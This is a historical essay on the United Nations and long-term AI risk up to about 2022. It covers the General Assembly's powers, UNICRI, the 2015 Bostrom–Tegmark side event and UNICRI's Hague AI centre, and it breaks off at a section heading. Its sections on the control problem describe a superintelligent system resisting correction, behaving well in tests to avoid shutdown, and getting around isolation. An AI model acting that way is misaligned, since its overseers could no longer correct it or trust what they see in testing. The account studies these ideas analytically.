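# The United Nations and long-term AI risk before 2023: from UNICRI to Our Common Agenda

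## What the United Nations can do, and what long-term AI risk meant in 2015

The idea that artificial intelligence might one day endanger all of humanity came up at the United Nations (UN) in October 2015, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke about it at UN Headquarters in New York, at an event that the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, helped run. UNICRI later opened an AI centre in The Hague. In September 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres released *Our Common Agenda*, a report to governments in which he proposed new bodies and reports on extreme risks and future generations.

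In 2015, long-term AI risk meant the possibility that future AI systems, far more capable than those that existed then, would cause lasting, very large harm, above all by escaping human control. How much the UN did about it depends partly on the powers of each part of the organisation, since a speech, a report and a resolution have very different weight.

### Resolutions and reports

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council, the smaller body that deals with threats to peace. The main limit is that the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute the Security Council is already handling unless the Council asks it to. The Assembly can therefore easily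 take up a new subject such as AI.

Its resolutions, however, are recommendations and do not legally bind member states, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run student simulations of the Assembly. Only Security Council resolutions can be binding. Because the Assembly cannot compel states to act, its members try hard to agree, and they adopt roughly 80 per cent of resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. A state can join a consensus and still explain its reservations. Consensus makes governments more likely to act on a text, but it also gives each of them leverage over the wording, because a single request for a vote breaks it. Proposals that some governments dislike are therefore likely to be weakened or dropped during negotiation.

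The Assembly has firmer authority over the UN itself. It approves the budget and divides the expenses among the members, and a state that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. It can also create any subsidiary organs it needs. So although the Assembly could not order any government to regulate AI, it could set up and fund an office to study the subject, and ask that office for a report by a fixed date.

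The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff. *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter makes him the UN's "chief administrative officer". He reports to the Assembly every year, carries out the functions the Assembly and the other main organs assign him, and may bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Neither he nor his staff may take instructions from a government.

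These are powers to report, warn and administer. The chapter contains no power to make rules for states, approve the budget or create an organ of the Assembly. A proposal in one of the Secretary-General's reports therefore binds nobody, although the Charter does not say this explicitly. Governments have not yet agreed to it, and the Assembly controls the money and organs that the UN itself would need to carry it out.

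Suppose the Secretary-General proposes a new council on extreme risks. The Assembly debates his report, and member states then negotiate their own text, in which they may accept the council, alter it, ask for more detail or leave it out. If the council would cost money, the Assembly must also follow rule 153 of its rules of procedure, which is reproduced in the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*. A committee that recommends such a resolution must attach the Secretary-General's cost estimate, and the Assembly may not vote until the Fifth Committee, its budget committee, has had the chance to state the effect on the UN's budget. The council is created only once the Assembly adopts the text.

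Member states may also only "take note" of a report. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision from the Assembly's President, defines both terms as neutral, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. The Assembly adopted the decision on 7 September 2001. A resolution in which governments take note of a proposal is therefore not evidence that they support it.

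The Secretary-General appoints the staff, under regulations that the Assembly sets, and directs their work, so he can presumably start a modest project inside the Secretariat without a new resolution. Its size would depend on posts and money that the Assembly has already approved, or on donors.

### UNICRI and its donors

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) is under the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN organ made up of member states, rather than directly under the General Assembly. It began in Rome in 1968 as the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute and now has its headquarters in Turin. ECOSOC adopted the institute's present rules in the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989).

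A UN institute works within a mandate, a written statement of what its parent body wants it to do. According to UNICRI's *Mission and Statute*, the institute helps governments and other organisations develop and carry out better policies on crime prevention and the administration of justice, and it follows the priorities of the UN's Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice. For 2019 to 2022, the institute listed seven threats and challenges, including violent extremism, organised crime and environmental crime. The list does not name AI, and the closest entry is "high-tech security". Research on how criminals might use AI, or how police forces should use it, fits such a mandate easily, but research on keeping a future superhuman system under control would be marginal to it at best.

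A Board of Trustees governs the institute. Seven of its members are elected and serve in a personal capacity. The other four are the director and representatives of Italy, the Secretary-General and the UN's development programme. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, the Board approves the work programme and the budget proposal and reports to ECOSOC through the crime commission. Governments' involvement in this can be slight. ECOSOC's *Report of the Board of Trustees on major activities* (2016) covered the institute's work in 2015, the year of the Bostrom and Tegmark talks. ECOSOC took note of the report on 26 July 2016. If the Assembly's definition of "takes note" also applies to ECOSOC, its members neither approved nor disapproved of anything in the report.

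Voluntary contributions funded all of UNICRI's work in 2017. It named as its primary donors six states (Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Thailand and the United States), the European Commission and the European Union, along with several companies, foundations and international organisations. In a statement of June 2025, UNICRI (2025) still described itself as "exclusively voluntary funded". With a willing donor, the institute can take up a new topic such as AI without waiting for 193 governments to agree on a budget. A new centre there therefore shows that its Board and some donor wanted one, but not that the member states as a whole decided anything.

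### Side events

Much of what people describe as having happened "at the UN" happened at side events, which run alongside official meetings. InforMEA's *Side events*, an entry on a UN website about environmental treaties, gives a definition that also fits other fields. Side events are usually panels, workshops, seminars or launches, and the organisers may be a secretariat, states, international organisations or non-governmental groups.

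In October 2015, an administrative instruction (United Nations, 1996) governed the use of rooms at UN Headquarters for events. A permanent mission (a member state's delegation to the UN) could sponsor an event by submitting the programme and expected number of participants in writing at least three weeks ahead. A member of the mission had to attend and preside throughout, and the mission was fully responsible for the content. A UN department that sponsored an event had the same responsibility, and the event had to relate directly to the department's work programme. Outside groups could not hold events on the premises to advance their own aims.

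The instruction gives side events no procedure for adopting a text or committing the organisation, and it makes the sponsor responsible for the content. Its replacement, the United Nations' *Use of space at Headquarters in New York for meetings, conferences, events* (2019), is more explicit. It gives sponsors "sole responsibility" for content and requires officials to withdraw approval if they find that a sponsor is only lending its name so that an outside organisation can use the building. A talk at Headquarters can still matter, because diplomats hear it and may carry the idea further, but it is very weak evidence of a UN position.

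### Superintelligence and the control problem

The main source on long-term AI risk in 2015 was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. Bostrom was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest, including scientific research, planning and social skill. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. No superintelligent system existed in 2015, and neither did advanced AI in the broader sense of AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Bostrom did not claim to know when either would arrive, but he argued that the gap between them might be short, because a machine as good as people at AI research could help design its own successor,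 which could then design a better one.

The control problem is Bostrom's name for the unsolved question of how to keep a superintelligent system doing what people want. He argues that this is hard because intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal, including a trivial or badly specified one. But a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps that goal unchanged and gathers resources. On this argument, a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, even without any hostility to people. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up converting everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them.

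Testing may not reveal the fault in time. While a system is weak, behaving well helps it pursue its goal, whatever that goal is, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it. Its behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong enough to ignore its makers.

Bostrom divided the possible remedies into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world or installing alarms that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. He regarded capability control as a temporary aid at best, because a much cleverer system might find a way around any barrier, so safety depends mainly on getting the goals right before the system becomes powerful.

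The argument depends on premises that a reader may reject. Readers have much less cause for alarm if they expect progress to be slow enough for engineers to find and fix faults in one generation of systems before building the next, or if they think that training a system on human behaviour would give it roughly human aims. Bostrom claimed that nobody had shown either assumption to be safe to rely on.

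### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Losing control of a superintelligent system is one of a larger class of dangers. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures* from about 2018, describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk, in the definition the paper takes from Bostrom, is one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or damage its prospects so badly that they never recover.

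A global catastrophe differs from an existential one in whether humanity can recover. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies later rebuilt. An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. If people survived indefinitely under a system they could neither correct nor remove, humanity might still lose its potential. The list includes superintelligence, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and an official who speaks of existential risk may mean any of these, or climate change or nuclear war.

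The field was young when the subject came to UN Headquarters. Among the organisations Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge dates from 2012 and the Future of Life Institute from 2014. They mention, as notable early steps in policy, a chapter in the 2014 annual report of the United Kingdom's chief scientific adviser and a later report sponsored by the Finnish government. None of their examples is from the UN. Toby Ord did not publish his widely cited estimates of the likelihood of existential catastrophes until 2020.

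### Two other concerns that share the name "AI risk"

"AI risk" can also mean misuse, in which a criminal, a terrorist group or an army uses AI to do harm. In these cases the system does what its user wants. The usual responses are police work, export controls and arms treaties, and several UN bodies had mandates in these areas long before anyone asked them about AI.

Harm from systems already in use is a separate problem. A program that helps to select job applicants may treat women unfairly, or a face recognition system may lead the police to the wrong man. Such harm can happen without anyone intending it, and the systems involved have only ordinary abilities. Those responsible can switch them off, repair them or pay compensation, provided that someone notices the harm and has the authority to act. In long-term AI risk, people may be unable to stop the system because it is capable enough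 to prevent them.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. An army that hands decisions to a system it does not understand is misusing AI and may also be losing control of it. Researchers also disagreed about which concern deserved attention. In a special issue article on the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, Aicardi and colleagues called speculation about general AI somewhat premature and complained that it drew attention away from more pressing problems with specialised systems. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that too strong a focus on certain risks can blind people to others, but denied that attention to one must come at the expense of another. They thought that work on near-term technology might help to avert longer-term threats. A research field can grow by adding people, so it may be able to address both kinds of risk. This is less obvious for a UN institute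 with a fixed mandate and a handful of donors, where a programme on crime and AI may be the only AI programme.

### Three questions for a UN document

A text on "emerging technologies" or "existential threats" may be broad enough to include AI, and may even have been written with AI in mind, but a reader cannot assume so unless it names AI.

In a UN document, the phrase "risks of AI" can refer to present tools and their misuse or to future systems beyond human control. The document's examples and remedies are better guides to which is meant. If the remedies are training for police officers and rules on personal data, the document is about tools already in use. Language about machines that exceed human abilities, or that people could no longer direct, points to long-term AI risk.

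UN activities differ in whether they give any body a duty, money or a deadline. A General Assembly resolution provides all three when member states use it to ask a named office for a report by a certain date and fund the writing. A side event provides none of them. A report by the Secretary-General may describe a new body in full, including its members and first task, but it also provides none of them until governments, or the Secretary-General within his own limited powers, act on it.

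## October 2015: Bostrom and Tegmark speak at UN Headquarters

On 7 October 2015, during the General Assembly's annual session, Georgia's permanent mission to the UN held a side event in New York titled "CBRN National Action Plans ... the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials and weapons. UNICRI helped to organise the event. According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries took part. Bostrom and Max Tegmark both spoke. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology.

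The meeting took place on 7 October, according to UNICRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and *PHL Teams Up with Morocco and Georgia to Form UN Group* (2015), a news item from the Philippine Mission to the UN, which took part. The technology website Gizmodo put the meeting on 14 October. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) rules out that date, because the school published it on 12 October and placed the talk in the previous week. Gizmodo probably took its date from Tegmark's web post about the talks, *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015), which went up with the video on 14 October.

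### Why a meeting on CBRN plans took up AI

A CBRN national action plan sets out how a country will prevent, detect, prepare for and respond to incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, whether the cause is a crime, an accident or a natural event. It gives the many ministries and agencies involved common goals and divides the tasks among them, while each keeps its own job. Georgia wrote its plan within the CBRN Centres of Excellence, a programme that began in 2010 with European Union money and had more than 50 participating countries by 2015. UNICRI, which depends on voluntary contributions, was one of the bodies that ran the programme, and CBRN work offered it an established donor and many partner governments.

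Georgia was the first partner country to adopt a national action plan on CBRN threats, according to UNICRI's *Official Approval of the Georgian CBRN National Action Plan* (2015). Its government adopted a CBRN strategy in February 2014, and officials from eleven ministries and agencies met in Tbilisi that May to start work on the plan. Georgia's coordinating council approved the plan on 10 March 2015, to run until 2019.

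Georgia had its own reasons to care about the subject. In *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, a statement to an Assembly committee on 12 October 2015, Kanchaveli, a counsellor at the Georgian mission, said that smugglers had tried several times in recent years to move nuclear and radioactive materials through the fifth of the country that she described as occupied. She did not mention AI, although her mission had hosted Bostrom and Tegmark five days earlier. This is weak evidence that AI was not among Georgia's main concerns, since a short statement on terrorism has to leave many things out.

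Georgia and UNICRI had held a similar side event a year earlier, "CBRN National Action Plans: Meeting the Challenges of International Security", and in 2015 the organisers kept the format and theme and added AI. Neither the 2014 event's title nor UNICRI's summary of the discussion mentions AI. UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (2014) lists among the speakers the Secretary-General's chef de cabinet and the chair of the Security Council's 1540 Committee, which oversees a resolution meant to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Philippines, Morocco and Cambodia also presented their plans, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Georgia.

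The addition probably came from UNICRI, which launched a programme on AI and robotics that year. Irakli Beridze, then a senior adviser at the institute and later head of its AI centre, worked on both subjects. UNICRI's *First meeting of the working group on chemical threats* (2014) records him at the Tbilisi meeting where Georgian officials began drafting their plan. Global Initiative's *Irakli Beridze* credits him with organising events at the General Assembly to look for "synergies between traditional threats and the new risks posed by AI". The 2015 meeting fits that description, but this doesn't prove that he chose the speakers.

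The AI part of the meeting followed nearly two hours of other business, starting at 1 hour 49 minutes in UNICRI's list of recordings. Tegmark begins about five minutes after that and Bostrom at about 2 hours 14 minutes, so Tegmark had roughly twenty minutes. The figure of 130 participants is for the whole meeting and does not show how many heard either talk.

### Bostrom's talk

Gizmodo published the fullest written report of Bostrom's talk. He told the delegates that superintelligence poses an existential risk, a term he defined almost exactly as he had in his earlier work.

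Bostrom's broader claim was that human activity threatens humanity's future over the next hundred years far more than natural disasters do. "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category," he said, meaning that people create them. He argued that humans have already survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but that this century they will introduce things that have never existed before. He thought most of the plausible threats would come from technologies still to be invented.

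Bostrom argued that if humanity has survived a hazard for thousands of centuries, that hazard is unlikely to wipe it out in the next one. A technology that does not exist yet has no such record. This removes one reason for thinking the technology safe but does not show that it is dangerous, so Bostrom needed a separate argument about AI.

Bostrom presented the control problem as the most critical challenge raised by superintelligence. He said there are plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful, and he warned that the "superficially plausible" remedies people usually think of at once fail on closer examination. Better methods of control were therefore an open research problem.

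Gizmodo did not report which remedies Bostrom had in mind. One remedy he had criticised in *Superintelligence* was isolating the AI system. Isolation is less secure than it sounds, because a system is useless if nobody can communicate with it, and it can influence anyone who reads its answers.

Bostrom also said that the methods of control have to exist before anyone builds the system. This is much stricter than what a CBRN plan demands, which includes prevention but also assumes that some incidents will happen and that the authorities will be able to detect and contain them. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligent system that escapes control could defeat any attempt at containment, so a country could not rely on its emergency services if prevention failed.

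He closed by recommending a field of research devoted to foundational and technical work on the control problem, and an effort to attract some of the best mathematicians and computer scientists to it. He also called for close research collaboration between AI safety researchers and AI developers. He asked everyone involved to build what he called the Common Good Principle into all long-range AI projects. This principle holds that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all of humanity, rather than for particular individuals or companies.

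The first three of these were mainly tasks for researchers, laboratories and their funders. Governments could have helped by paying for the research, but Gizmodo reported no request for a treaty, a regulation or a new UN body. The Common Good Principle was more obviously political, since it concerns who should benefit from the technology. As reported, though, it was a principle for projects to adopt, with no rule on who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

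In *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter was surprised by the choice of audience. The commenter recalled Bostrom saying earlier that policy action could help prevent other existential risks but could do little about AI at that time, except perhaps by providing more funding. The recommendations are consistent with that view. Bostrom may have wanted to make governments aware of the problem without thinking that they could yet do much about it.

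### Tegmark's talk

Written accounts give much less detail about what Tegmark said. He wrote that he and Bostrom had been invited to speak "about how to avoid AI risk", and that it was his first visit to the UN. According to Gizmodo, the two men agreed that AI could change society in profoundly positive ways, and both asked how it might quickly get out of control.

To explain Tegmark's reasoning, Gizmodo cited an article he wrote in 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The four warned against complacency about superintelligent machines. They imagined systems that could outwit financial markets, invent things faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop "weapons we cannot even understand". They argued that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but that the long-term effects depend on whether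 it can be controlled at all.

Tegmark was also interested in effects of AI well short of superintelligence. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), an essay from the months around the event, he argued that the most interesting question about AI is what people do about it, and described how his institute was bringing AI researchers together with economists and lawyers. They were studying questions such as what happens to people if machines gradually replace them at work, and when, if ever, machines will outdo humans at all intellectual tasks.

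Tegmark's essay *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016) appeared three months after the UN meeting. In it he described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. He illustrated this with 2015 headlines about a program that had taught itself 49 Atari games, a Pentagon request for money for AI weapons, the editing of genes in human embryos and a Russian cobalt bomb. This framing would have suited an audience of CBRN officials, since it treats AI, biology and nuclear weapons as parts of one problem. The essay is evidence of his thinking at about that time, but he may have said something quite different in New York.

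### How the organisers described the briefing

UNICRI's account of the day describes a briefing on the "current and likely future capabilities" of AI and autonomous robotics, which could change the nature of security. The briefing was meant to encourage responsible development and reduce future misuse. The account does not name Bostrom or Tegmark, and it does not mention superintelligence or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system.

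UNICRI singled out the danger of terrorism. It wrote that AI and robotics would appeal strongly to terrorist organisations and other non-state groups that wanted to use CBRN materials, above all because autonomous systems could deliver them. At the meeting, Cindy Smith, the institute's director, spoke of a shared responsibility to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". She argued that no country could protect itself alone and that governments had to look beyond their borders to keep their citizens safe.

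Beridze's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, slides for a November 2016 talk in The Hague, gives examples of the kind of incident that worried the institute. In April 2015, six months before the New York meeting, a drone carrying radioactive material landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Between October 2014 and February 2015, French authorities reported drones flying over nuclear facilities at night. A person can fly a drone by remote control, so neither incident required AI. Autonomy would matter if it let an attacker send several drones at once or stay far from the target.

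The distinction Tegmark and his co-authors drew in 2014, between who controls AI and whether it can be controlled at all, describes the gap between the organisers and their guests quite well. UNICRI's scenario was misuse, for which the officials in the room already had remedies, such as police work and better protection of dangerous materials. Bostrom was asking whether anyone would be in control. Police work would not help if a system escaped the control of a well-meaning laboratory, and research on the control problem would not stop a terrorist from using a drone that works as intended.

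The two sides had something in common. Bostrom's claim that the worst dangers come from human technology applies to an engineered disease as much as to AI, as does Smith's point about borders. UNICRI also wrote that its new programme would consider risks from "present-day and potential future" AI, which is broad enough to include superintelligence. However, a government official who read only UNICRI's account would have learned that AI might help terrorists, but had no reason to suspect that the speakers had discussed human extinction.

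A year later, a slide in a UNICRI presentation by Beridze described the 2015 event as a discussion of "emerging technologies" with the two professors. Another slide, straight after those on drones, was titled "An Existential Risk?" UNICRI still raised the idea, but gave it only one slide in a talk largely about robots, drones and the uses of AI for development.

### Press coverage

Journalists and bloggers mostly reversed the emphasis. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted Gizmodo's article on 16 October under its headline, *Experts Warn UN Panel About the Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* (2015). The headline is misleading about the setting, because a reader could easily take "UN panel" to mean a body the UN had appointed to examine superintelligence, when the audience was at a side event about CBRN plans.

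The article itself was more careful. It named Georgia and UNICRI as the organisers, said the meeting was about security risks from new technologies, including CBRN materials, and described the part on superintelligence as a special discussion. It left out the national action plans and the terrorists, and nearly everything else was about the two speakers. The writer added that superintelligence might be decades away but it was never too early to start.

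A week later, the technology blog 33rd Square covered the event without mentioning CBRN. *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak to the UN about the Threat of AI* (2015) introduced it as an event where the two men discussed existential threats to humanity, and gave the point in the long video where each talk began. Readers who skipped to the talks would have missed the first two hours, which covered the reason for the meeting. The Oxford Martin School, which included Bostrom's institute, gave a more balanced account that described a side event on CBRN materials and mentioned Georgia's plan.

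One mission and one UN institute gave the subject about an hour at most, at the end of a meeting on something else. This is thin support for one LessWrong commenter's conclusion that "the global elite" was now taking the problem seriously.

### What the event led to

The side event could not adopt decisions, and no government there promised to act on superintelligence. At the event, Lourdes Yparraguirre, the Philippine ambassador, read a joint statement in which the Philippines, Morocco and Georgia created a UN Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance. A group of friends is an informal set of states that promotes a topic within the UN. This one intended to raise CBRN issues with member states and the Secretariat, including in the Security Council, and to help countries improve their ability to deal with such threats.

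One government official, Felix Villasanta, came close to a commitment on new technology. Villasanta, who ran the Philippine commission against organised crime, said that his country would revisit its plan for CBRN incidents if it needed to take account of recent advances and the threats from new technologies.

AI stayed on the group's agenda for a while. Beridze's slides quote Kaha Imnadze, the Georgian ambassador and chair of the group, speaking in New York on 7 December 2015 about "enhancing international awareness" of what AI and autonomous robotics could do now and in the future. By October 2016 the group had 14 members, and it held another side event with UNICRI, this time on CBRN risks and terrorism. A panel there discussed AI along with very small drones, biological threats and cyber security. In *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Risk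 Mitigation* (2016), UNICRI repeated almost word for word its 2015 sentence about terrorists and autonomous delivery. It also reported that speakers had announced the opening of its AI centre in The Hague.

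## 2015 to 2022: how UNICRI's AI centre was founded and what it worked on

UNICRI's AI centre grew out of a programme on AI and robotics that the institute had started before Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at the October event in New York. UNICRI (2017) dates the programme's start to 2014, while UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a later description, gives "early 2015". UNICRI announced the centre a year after the talks. The talks may have helped UNICRI to interest governments in the idea, but its announcements of the centre do not credit them.

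### From programme to centre

On 29 September 2016, during the next General Assembly session, UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, announced that the institute was opening a centre on AI and robotics in The Hague, the first in the UN system. According to UNICRI's published text, the centre aimed to improve understanding of the "risk-benefit duality" of the two technologies by collecting and spreading knowledge and raising awareness. Smith mainly promised that officials would understand the risks and benefits better and begin to discuss solutions "in an appropriate and balanced manner", and she did not promise technical research or rules for developers.

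A UN office needs an agreement with its host country because its premises and staff have legal immunities there. Smith and Johan van der Werff, the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations, signed one on 7 September 2017. It entered into force the same day, according to *Host State Agreement* (2017) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. UNICRI dates the centre's opening to that month.

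The Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, published the host country agreement as *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017). Much of it concerns taxes, immunities and police protection for the building. Under Article 2, the centre carries out its functions "in accordance with the mandate of UNICRI", as set out in the institute's 1989 statute and in any later UN decision specifically about UNICRI. The preamble states that UNICRI wants the centre in order to help it implement that mandate, and cites no resolution on AI. The centre therefore began under UNICRI's crime and justice mandate, with no separate mandate for AI.

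The centre held its formal launch on 10 July 2019 at the Peace Palace, the seat of the International Court of Justice. Ambassadors, academics and representatives of international organisations and companies attended. However, 2017 is the better founding date, because by the launch the centre had been working for almost two years and had published a report with INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

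### Money and staff

At the launch, UNICRI (2019) named three supporters: the Dutch foreign ministry, the municipality of The Hague, and 1QBit, a Canadian quantum computing company it called its "strategic partner". Two 1QBit representatives had already spoken at earlier events, Landon Downs at UNICRI's side event at the General Assembly in October 2016 and Natalie Mullin at a workshop the following February.

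Saskia Bruines, The Hague's deputy mayor, said at the launch that the city wanted to use its position as a city of peace and justice to develop the law further, and that she hoped more UN-related organisations would come. HSD Foundation's *UNICRI Establishes the first United Nations Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), published by a local security network, also presented the centre as supporting the city's international standing. A city with these aims benefits from hosting a UN office whatever aspect of AI the office studies.

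UNICRI's announcements do not give the centre's budget. The centre started with a staff of two to three, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN to set up AI and robot monitoring station in The Hague* (2017). A Dutch government directory, Rijksoverheid's *UNICRI*, listed four people in early 2026: Irakli Beridze as head, an associate programme officer and two fellows. The directory may leave out consultants and people who work elsewhere.

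The host agreement allows the centre to raise money in any way it considers desirable, but it needs the Dutch authorities' consent to do so in the Netherlands. The centre had a handful of staff and no guaranteed income from the UN's regular budget, so it could do little substantial work unless someone funded it.

### "Risk-benefit duality", 2015 to 2017

UNICRI used the phrase "risk-benefit duality" in nearly every early description of the centre. It means only that the same technology can both help and harm, so it was broad enough to cover almost any subject, including long-term AI risk.

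That subject came up on 30 November 2015 at a briefing that UNICRI organised with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Hague Security Delta. The briefing was held at the OPCW, which is also in The Hague and carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons, alongside the annual conference of the treaty's member states. Hamid Ali Rao, the OPCW's deputy director-general, said that autonomous machines could detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Experts warned that criminals and terrorists could exploit the same advances.

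UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) reports that the experts then looked further ahead and recognised that progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly what this field also calls advanced AI) or superintelligence "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature". UNICRI was more explicit here than in its account of the October event, but it gave the idea only one cautious sentence and did not explain how the harm would come about. Smith proposed dialogue among scientists, officials, security specialists and companies, a response that would suit any new technology.

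Much of the programme's early work was for journalists. On 23 and 24 March 2016 it ran a course in The Hague with the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch centre for international relations, for journalists and staff of international organisations from nearly 30 countries. According to UNICRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the speakers included Niel Bowerman of the University of Oxford, an official of the British defence ministry and a representative of the OPCW. Hallie Siegel, a former editor of the robotics website Robohub, complained that people tend to imagine "Terminator-style robots taking over the world" and wanted reporting on the economic, legal and political forces behind automation instead. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, asked for regulation that places responsibility on the people behind the robots.

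UNICRI held a second briefing for the chemical weapons conference in November 2016, on mobile data collection, big data and AI. Beridze's slides dated 28 November, which include the one headed "An Existential Risk?", were probably for this event. Elsewhere in the deck, he gave four examples of how AI could serve the UN's development goals: finding markets for small producers, predicting outbreaks of disease, planning lessons for individual pupils and analysing information in a disaster. He then turned to chemical inspections and drones. He also listed the programme's aims, which were to build an international infrastructure for identifying risks and benefits, bring the interested parties together and develop informed national and international policies.

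A workshop at the University of Cambridge on 6 and 7 February 2017 brought UNICRI closest to the researchers who studied long-term AI risk. The speakers included Kyle Scott from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Stephen Cave from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies the effects of AI. The audience was again mostly journalists, along with academics, companies and international organisations from 20 countries. However, UNICRI's *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) mentions Scott and Cave only in its list of speakers. It quotes Sharkey at length, including his view that the threat comes from how people apply AI and not from its development, whereas Bostrom's argument about control implies that the development of AI is itself a threat.

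The published proceedings, *The Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, record John Havens, who worked on ethics at the engineering association IEEE, saying that the Singularity "may still be far away". The Singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human understanding. He thought technology was already changing people and that this deserved attention now. He asked how machines could know what people value if people do not know it themselves. Bostrom's work raises a similar question about how to give a system the right goals, but Havens proposed ethical standards for products and better measures of well-being. In another session, Sharkey described how armed drones were spreading from armies to police forces, with one model carrying pepper spray for use on crowds.

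A month later, in March 2017, Beridze spoke at the Geneva motor show. His slides, *How artificial intelligence and machine learning will change vehicles and transport* (Beridze, 2017), covered cyber-attacks on networks of self-driving cars, the data that cars collect about their owners and the loss of millions of jobs. He listed policies on self-driving cars and research on how people interact with them among the topics for the new centre, so he was still planning work that had little to do with crime.

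### What Beridze told the press in 2017

Much of the newspaper coverage of the centre's opening was based on an interview that Beridze gave to the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*. He said the risks ranged from the effects of mass unemployment to criminals using AI, and that the biggest threat was the speed of change. "This can make for instability if society does not adapt quickly enough," DutchNews.nl quoted him as saying.

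He said less about war than the headlines implied. He mentioned a UN expert group on autonomous military robots as an example of the temporary arrangements elsewhere in the organisation, and contrasted it with his own office, which he called the first permanent one on the subject. The journalists supplied most of the material on killer robots, having just reported on an open letter from more than 100 technology leaders urging the UN to act against autonomous weapons.

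The Irish Times' *New UN agency set to monitor threats from AI and robotics* opened by saying that some aspects of AI and robotics had recently been called "the biggest existential threat" facing humanity, but Beridze did not use such words in the article. He told the newspaper that police were studying how criminals and terrorists were likely to use AI, and that governments and economists were worried about jobs. IBTimes UK turned his conditional remark about instability into a dramatic headline, *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute*.

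UNICRI said that the centre would follow global developments. Beridze said that one of its most important tasks was to build a network of experts from business, research, civil society and government, and that it would start concrete projects and "not be a talking club". He did not want it to plead for "a ban or a brake on technologies". A call for developers to solve the control problem before building more capable systems would be hard to reconcile with that position, because it could easily amount to a brake.

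Some people outside the UN hoped for more attention to the long term. In Intelligent Automation Network's *Imagining a global security framework for artificial intelligence*, a trade article on the new centre, the technology executive Tom Charman complained that developers were building intelligent machines without considering long-term risks such as control and verification. Huw Price, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, warned that powerful systems would do exactly what people told them and would find any loophole in the instructions. He used Stuart Russell's example of a household robot that cooks the neighbour's cat because nobody told it that pets are not food. Price called this the value alignment problem and thought AI could not be safe in the long run unless it was solved. UNICRI later listed a "Centre for Future Intelligence", presumably Price's, among its AI centre's partners,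 but the projects it went on to describe were not about value alignment.

### Jobs and policing, 2018 to 2020

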